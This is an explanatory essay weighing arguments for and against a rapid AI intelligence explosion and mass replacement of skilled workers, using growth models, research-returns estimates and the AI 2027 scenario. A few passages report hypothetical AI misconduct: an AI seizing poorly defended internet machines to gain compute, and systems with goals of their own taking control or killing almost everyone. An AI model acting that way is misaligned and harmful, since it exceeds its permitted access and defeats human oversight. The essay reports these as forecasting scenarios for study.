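# Rapid AI Self-Improvement and the Future of Skilled Work: The Arguments For and Against

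## What the two disputes are about

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Some researchers expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Others accept that AI will help with research but doubt that the pace will change much, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. A separate dispute is about whether AI will replace most skilled workers. Some people expect it to, while sceptics argue that real work is too complex for AI to take over, or that many jobs are social roles which only a person can fill. People often treat the two disputes as one, assuming that if an intelligence explosion happens, AI will also replace most skilled workers.

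The older dispute began as speculation and is now a practical matter for AI companies. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) described two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, as racing to automate AI research.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an explosion its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs:

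1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to design something better than itself.
3. Its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good named this the "intelligence explosion".
4. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

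The weak point is the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the series levels off about 21 percent above where it started. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the same point about companies: a company's research raises its profits, which pay for more research, but no company has taken over the world that way, because a dollar of research can return less than a dollar.

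Good also assumed a more capable machine than the argument needs. To start the loop, a machine has to be skilled at AI research, which is a narrow capability. It doesn't need the broad capabilities that produce value across the economy, such as running a hospital ward or persuading a jury. Much of the confusion between the two disputes comes from conflating these two kinds of capability.

### The 2008 debate

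In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom", a sound effect, became the nickname for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. In the original version, this happens inside a single project.

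In Yudkowsky's account, evolution produced brains, and brains produced science and technology, but these products hardly ever changed what had designed them. Science builds on earlier science while the human brain stays the same, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own code could also change the intelligence doing the work. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares the difference to that between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. Yudkowsky argued that this feedback should make improvement either peter out quickly or run away, because a steady climb at a pace comfortable for humans would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape.

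He expected the decisive jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He thought more hardware might also make a slowly improving AI start improving rapidly, for example if it rented a large amount of computing power or seized poorly defended machines on the internet. He compared this to a pile of uranium that goes critical because someone has added more uranium.

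Yudkowsky did not forecast the curve and said that nobody could calculate it. A reader objected that someone who cannot calculate the curve cannot justifiably call a gentle one unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the range of speeds humans would find manageable is very narrow, so one can judge the curve unlikely to fall within it without knowing its exact path. That is a fair answer if all speeds are about equally likely beforehand, but Hanson argued that they are not, because economies have a long record of growing at steady rates.

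Hanson thought the best test of the idea was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 he demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team did not take over anything, and in the 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these come from a wide community of builders and users. He was also unconvinced by the mathematics of feedback, because anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. He argued that dozens of factors usually develop together, with several such loops among them and diminishing returns slowing them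 down, and that the result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling of the debate, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. "Gradual" fits how the change would spread but understates its speed. Hanson explained the forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. Among hunter-gatherers, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut that to about 900 years, and with industry, world output came to double about every 15 years. If another jump of similar size came, Hanson wrote, output would double every week to every month. (The essay's multipliers, 60 to 250, give three weeks to three months.) The likely cause would be machines able to do most mental work as well as people, and the whole economy would speed up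 together, with no single project far ahead.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's underlying disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, a few deep insights that one team might find and keep to itself. Hanson put more weight on accumulated content, which is hard for one team to gather alone. They also disagreed about which past events to compare. Hanson used the rise of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the appearance of human minds. Both lists had too few cases to settle the dispute. Neither man was considering systems like today's, and Hanson's best guess was that human-level machines would come from copying human brains, neuron by neuron, into software.

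### How fast, how concentrated, how far

The word "takeoff" covers separate questions about speed, concentration and extent, and people who seem to disagree about one are often disagreeing about another.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their reputations suggest. Yudkowsky thought a foom could take a week but wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson's scenario, an economy that doubles every month, would also be very fast by any ordinary standard.

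They disagreed more sharply about concentration. When Hanson pointed out that a two-year foom, if visible halfway through, would leave the world a year to destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local event and that projects had kept secrets for two years before. They debated the issue in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had, and Hanson argued against it.

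Another question is how far the process runs before it hits a limit. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming about sixty doublings of capability, measured by something like economic output, because an AI that starts out less capable than one person has to outgrow the whole world. Yudkowsky estimated hundredfold to millionfold growth in the first stretch after the critical point, enough for the AI to develop nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), with further growth after that. A much more modest possibility is that AI improves tenfold in six months and then stalls for a decade for lack of chips or data. That takeoff would be fast but would not go far, and its effect on employment would depend on what the systems could do when they stalled.

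### What it means to replace skilled workers

Skilled work takes long training to do well, usually a degree, an apprenticeship or a licence, followed by some years of practice. It includes software development, law, accounting, medicine, engineering, teaching and management, as well as trades such as plumbing and electrical work. Most of the argument is about desk-based skilled work, which an AI system can access through a computer, while replacing an electrician would also require a capable robot.

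The claim that AI will replace most skilled workers can be stated in a form that evidence could refute: by a specified date, AI will have cut employment in skilled occupations to less than half of what it would have been without AI. The comparison is with a world without AI because employment also falls in recessions and rises as the population grows. The claim needs a date because a forecast for 2035 requires very different evidence from one for 2075.

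"Replace" has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense is displacement, a fall in the demand for human labour in an occupation because AI does the work. If an agency that employed twenty translators now employs two to check what the software produces, the occupation still exists, but eighteen people need other work. In the strong sense, nobody would work as a translator. Sceptics often argue against the strong sense, for example by saying that there will always be human judges or doctors. They may be right, but the claim about *most* skilled workers needs only the weak sense, which clearly applies to a profession that keeps a tenth of its members.

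It also helps to distinguish tasks from jobs. Drafting contracts is one of many tasks in a lawyer's job, which also carries responsibility for the outcome. Software that drafts contracts may leave the lawyer with more clients or with none. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) restate the standard finding of earlier research that the tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while the tasks that complement it tend to gain value. Economists use "exposure" for the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure measures what is technically possible, so a high score alone does not show whether jobs will disappear. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in who uses the tools.

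How much of a job AI can take over depends on the kind of system. A chatbot answers a person who stays in charge of the work. For example, an accountant might ask about a tax rule, read the reply and file the return. An agent uses tools to carry out many steps with little supervision, so the accountant could give it the client's records and get back a finished return to review. Agents threaten employment more directly because they take over both the tasks and the steps between them.

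In late 2026 workplaces use both chatbots, which search, summarise and draft, and agents, which carry out tasks themselves, though most workers have seen little of the agents. When Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* described coding agents, they could already write and revise software unaided for an hour or more. They now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) describes agents taking on the execution of work in general, but Microsoft sells such agents, and surveys of workers show more modest changes. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study in which about 28 percent of US employees used AI at least weekly. Frequent users told the polling firm Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration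 or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly, while the 9 percent who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers have taken it up.

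### Four combinations

Either answer about an explosion is compatible with either answer about jobs.

In one scenario, an intelligence explosion, or "foom", leads to the mass replacement of workers. A company automates its own research, and within a year its systems far surpass human experts. It sells them through software that offices already use, and employers find that a subscription does the work of a department. Robots designed by the same systems follow a few years later. Forecasters who assume that foom would lead directly to unemployment usually have something like this in mind. Employment was hardly the issue in Yudkowsky's own version, because an AI that underwent foom with the wrong goals could take control of the world.

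An explosion could also leave most skilled workers in place, at least for many years. Its gains might be confined to programming, mathematics and the training of AI models, where a computer can check the results quickly. The company might keep its scarce chips for further research instead of renting them to accountants. Hospitals would still need approval for new systems, courts would still require a licensed lawyer to take responsibility for a filing, and governments might restrict the strongest models. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use, would then move at the pace of these institutions rather than the pace of research.

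Mass replacement without a local explosion is close to what Hanson predicted. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. As computers take on most jobs, substitution can outweigh this effect and wages can fall. The essay in IEEE Spectrum compares this to a rising sea that creeps slowly up a beach and then suddenly floods a wide plateau. If computers took over all jobs, most people could no longer live on what their labour earned. Hanson stressed that none of this depends on how quickly machines become more intelligent, only on their becoming good enough and cheap enough. Growth does speed up, but as a result of replacement, the reverse of the usual causal order.

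Finally, neither might happen. Research problems could get harder about as fast as AI gets better at helping with them, so that progress continues at its old rate or slows. Workers would pass some tasks to AI and spend the time on others, and cheaper services would bring in more customers. Technology has mostly worked this way so far. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, Hanson noted, but raised that of machinists and car designers, and over the whole economy other workers have usually gained more than displaced workers lost.

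## The case for a rapid intelligence explosion

Good did not say how much each machine would improve on its designer. Researchers who defend the idea today try to estimate this from data. They start from a more ordinary case than an ultraintelligent machine, an AI company whose systems can do all the work of its research staff, and ask what would happen next if the company got no more chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) gives the broadest recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its reasoning comes from two earlier papers by researchers at Forethought, a research organisation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) set out the mechanism, and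 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimated its speed. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the three papers are closer to one line of argument than to three independent findings.

### Round the loop

"Software" in this argument means everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the network design, training method, data, and tools around the finished model. Suppose that AI systems do the research that improves this software, including proposing changes, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Some changes reduce the computing power, or "compute", that a model of a given ability needs, so a company can run more copies of it on its existing chips. Others let the company train a more capable model with the same compute. Either way, the company gets a larger or better research workforce without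 buying hardware, and can use that workforce to develop the next improvement.

From the start, the AI workforce could be much larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way.

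This assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first one might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the computing power needed to fall as software improves, so they think this would only delay the growth in labour.

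Chan and colleagues argue that the extra labour might matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. This is persuasive up to a point, but adding researchers might not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it. A restaurant would struggle if it lost nine of its ten cooks, but hiring ninety more would help less if it still had the same ovens.

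### Why software, and why AI research first

AI could also help design better chips or run the factories that make them. Each round of improvement in hardware takes years, because companies have to build the factories, make the chips and install them in data centres. A company can use better software almost immediately, so arguments for an explosion within months focus on software.

The software loop is the fastest, but it is also the least likely to sustain itself. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops can also reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which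 software research was fully automated but other sectors were only 5 percent automated. Growth in their model still became infinite within six years.

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's and have a strong commercial reason to speed them up. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps following its recent trend, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to carry out research projects that take several months.

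### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

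Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. The endless series of doublings takes eight months in total, after which the company would have infinitely many researchers.

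Nobody expects growth to actually become infinite. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use such models claim only that the curve might fit for a substantial period before something else takes over, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. Ord also shows that infinite growth would require the time for each cycle of self-improvement to shrink towards zero.

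### The growth equation

The same contest appears in an equation that economists use to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because some researchers pursue the same idea or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

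With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would therefore fade. In an ordinary economy it can continue because the number of researchers grows. An AI company that has automated its research has another source of labour, equal to its compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

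Compute is fixed, so only the last factor can change. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, software efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. In the toy example, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

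In this version of the equation, A determines how many researchers the chips can run but doesn't account for how clever they are. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues account for intelligence by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency. They describe this assumption as potentially questionable, and nobody has a good way to work out how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is equivalent to.

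### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r from the record of human research, before AI research is fully automated. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson give a rough example from computer science as a whole. The median type of algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of people in the field grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

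Chan and colleagues rely on better data from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For each field, they compared growth in research effort, measured by the number of papers, with growth in the efficiency of the field's algorithms. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

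These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extend down to about 0.7 and 0.4. Counting papers field by field also misses ideas that cross between fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a wider count that included slower-growing academic research might raise the estimates.

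Other problems push the estimates down. Researchers' access to compute grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from the chips. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute, they got an r slightly below 1. They also calculate that a standard allowance for fixed compute would cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1. They conclude that the existing data are too weak to settle the question and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Taken at face value, the estimates based on paper counts make acceleration more likely than not, but those who expect it cannot yet rule out that progress would slow down instead.

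### How long acceleration would take

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration might be slow. In the equation, a 1 percent rise in A raises the growth rate by (λ−β) percent. Since A grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at (λ−β) × g, which means that 1/g falls by λ−β every year. The pace has risen tenfold once 1/g has lost nine-tenths of its starting value. If g is the growth rate at the start, the time this takes is:

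0.9 / ((λ−β) × g)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), another Forethought paper, reports that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. That gives a starting rate of g = ln 3, or about 1.1 a year. At that rate, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 2.5 years if λ = 1 and β = 2/3, and in about 4.1 years if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The ratio of λ to β, r, is 1.5 in both cases. It determines whether progress accelerates, but the time the tenfold rise takes depends on the difference between λ and β.

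Chan and colleagues get a shorter time, about 1.5 years. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

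Part of the difference from the examples above comes from the faster start. If Chan and colleagues had started from threefold growth a year, their λ and β would have given about 2.1 years. Their λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord's account of the equation treats λ as at most 1 because it represents duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, the pace would take about three years to rise tenfold, even with the faster start.

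The estimate also assumes that r stays the same while efficiency rises about 500-fold, and that shortages of compute and data do not slow the work. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts with fully automated research progressing at today's pace and leaves out any immediate gain from millions of extra researchers.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden do include that immediate gain. Their simulation begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with 8 as the middle value. They chose the range by comparing several methods, including a survey in which five AI researchers gave answers implying a tenfold speed-up on average, and a simple economic model that gave a fifteenfold speed-up. They set the middle value below both of these estimates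 to be conservative.

They then estimate r, starting from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusting it for differences between the past and the scenario.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
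| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware with easy discoveries of its own | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Evidence supports some of these steps, but the sizes of most are matters of judgement, and a moderate change to one or two would bring the final figure below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60 percent of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so they estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump.

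They give a probability of about 60 percent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write coherently, and the first version of ChatGPT. Because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, making three years of total progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

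With the middle values, most of this comes from the initial jump. Even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, and in the simulation r falls below 1 well before that. Chan and colleagues' acceleration comes entirely from the feedback, so an argument that weakened one result might not weaken the other, even though the two look similar. For instance, someone who doubted that r was above 1 could still expect several years of progress in one year if the initial jump was large enough.

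A sudden jump may be unrealistic, because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easier discoveries. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran a version in which AI's help builds up over five years. They started it earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement, and the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose from 18 to 32 percent.

### What ends the process

In the simulation, the explosion ends because the software approaches the best that anyone could write for the available chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at this limit. Progress starts to slow once r drops below 1, which can happen while the software is still far from the limit.

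They estimate how far AI is from the limit on learning efficiency by comparing it with the brain. The estimate they use puts a person's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28. That leaves room for a ten-thousandfold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They also argue that human learning is far from the limit, because people don't live long enough to absorb much data and spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their profession. AI systems can also use learning methods that are physically impossible for brains.

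Allowing for uncertainty at each stage, they estimate that the total room for improvement is between a millionfold and 10^16-fold, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They describe this as one of the most uncertain parts of the model, partly because they had to guess how much several of the possible improvements would add. For ten years of progress to happen in one, the limit has to be more than ten years of progress away, and r has to stay high until software is close to that limit.

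People could also stop the process sooner. The simulation leaves out any pauses to understand new systems, test their safety or assess legal risks.

### Fast progress without acceleration

Progress that is slowing down can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By their definition this is a fizzle, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the current annual improvement in leading systems from software and hardware together. The systems would also start that year much more capable than today's.

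MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related argument about technology in general. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the total research effort that AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If these trends last until AI supplies as much research effort as people do, total effort will then grow almost as fast as AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their forecast relies on the number of chips continuing to grow, so it does not require a software explosion. It does require laboratories and factories to make use of the extra research effort, and they accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

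### AI 2027

The best-known scenario of a rapid explosion is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. Within a year, OpenBrain's systems far surpass people at every kind of mental work, and signs appear that the systems have goals of their own. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, changes its methods and keeps control of the AI.

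In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) relied less on estimates of r. They guessed how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next without more training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work at each stage.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up of software research | Time to next milestone with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
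| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | (none) |

The human-only times add up to more than a century of work, which AI does in about nine months. The first speed-up allows for bottlenecks. AI 2027 supposes that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times faster, but that research as a whole would go only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The later numbers are much harder to support. For the 95-year step, AI 2027 gives an 80 percent interval of 2.4 years to a million years. Its interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and it says that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.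 Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast, which puts the scenario towards the fast end of the model's range.

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had tried to make the story as plausible as they could while keeping it specific, and knew that many of the details were unlikely. They thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. Everyone on the team considered 2027 among the most likely years for the takeoff, although Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the team's revised forecast from December of that year, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because the team now expected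 AI to speed up research less before that point.

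## Objections from how research works

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the feedback loop. Ideas may get harder to find, researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as training runs, take a long time no matter how skilled the researchers are. All four would apply even if nobody outside the AI companies hindered the work.

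### Ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He criticises a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

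Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy catches come first, and gives examples of how costly later discoveries have become. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent far more on chip research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

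Thorstad argues that even if AI systems were much better researchers than people, this would not help for long, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected a total of about 11 billion in 2100.

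Those who expect an explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but think the research workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's example of computer chips suggests that it sometimes could. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace of progress held steady, so research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives returns to research effort (r) of about 5. Better chips did not produce more human researchers, so companies had to hire them. If the chips could have done the research themselves, returns this high would have been more than enough for progress to accelerate.

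That figure is too generous for software. As Chan and colleagues point out, estimates of this kind count spending on equipment as well as people, and a software explosion would have to happen without more equipment. They also estimate that an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains, while the number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow that much.

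Thorstad's argument is stronger on how far an explosion could go. A small decline in returns becomes a large one over many cycles of improvement, and past research cannot show what the returns will be after software has improved a thousandfold. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's model but a smaller one for Davidson and Houlden's, in which r already falls as software improves.

He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. This evidence is difficult to interpret because intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. Ord explains that a chess rating, for example, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is also improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

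### Experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, which takes compute. If a company suddenly had millions of automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. Better thinking could make each experiment more useful, but it's not clear by how much.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for it is:

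Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. The two factors of ½ give the inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so a lower ρ (rho) makes it harder for labour to replace compute. When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = √(K × L).

Suppose that compute stays at 1 while labour grows. The table shows how many times faster research would go.

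| Increase in labour | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6 | 1.98 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If labour is unlimited, 1/L falls to zero, and with K held at 1, Y is 2. An infinite number of perfect researchers would therefore only double the pace. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters at first.

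Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to sceptics who use estimates from other industries for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Estimates from across the economy give limits of roughly 2 to 100 times the present speed.

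Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more intelligent. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new ways to use the input they have most of. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

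Another reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments, and more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs reveal what works at that size, and that more efficient software does not allow more of them, because the largest runs use it too. Forethought responds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. Researchers could therefore run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence that these experiments have not been a strict limit on progress, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers and their total compute rose quickly over the same years and may have hidden some of the effect of running fewer of them.

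Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute bottlenecks would do little to slow an explosion early on but could well stop it later. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite these bottlenecks, effective training compute could increase a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware. It presents these numbers as tentative, in a rough research note.

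### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves. They first worked out what each possible answer would mean if AI did all the research and compute stayed fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, software progress explodes as long as r is above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula has to be above 1. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
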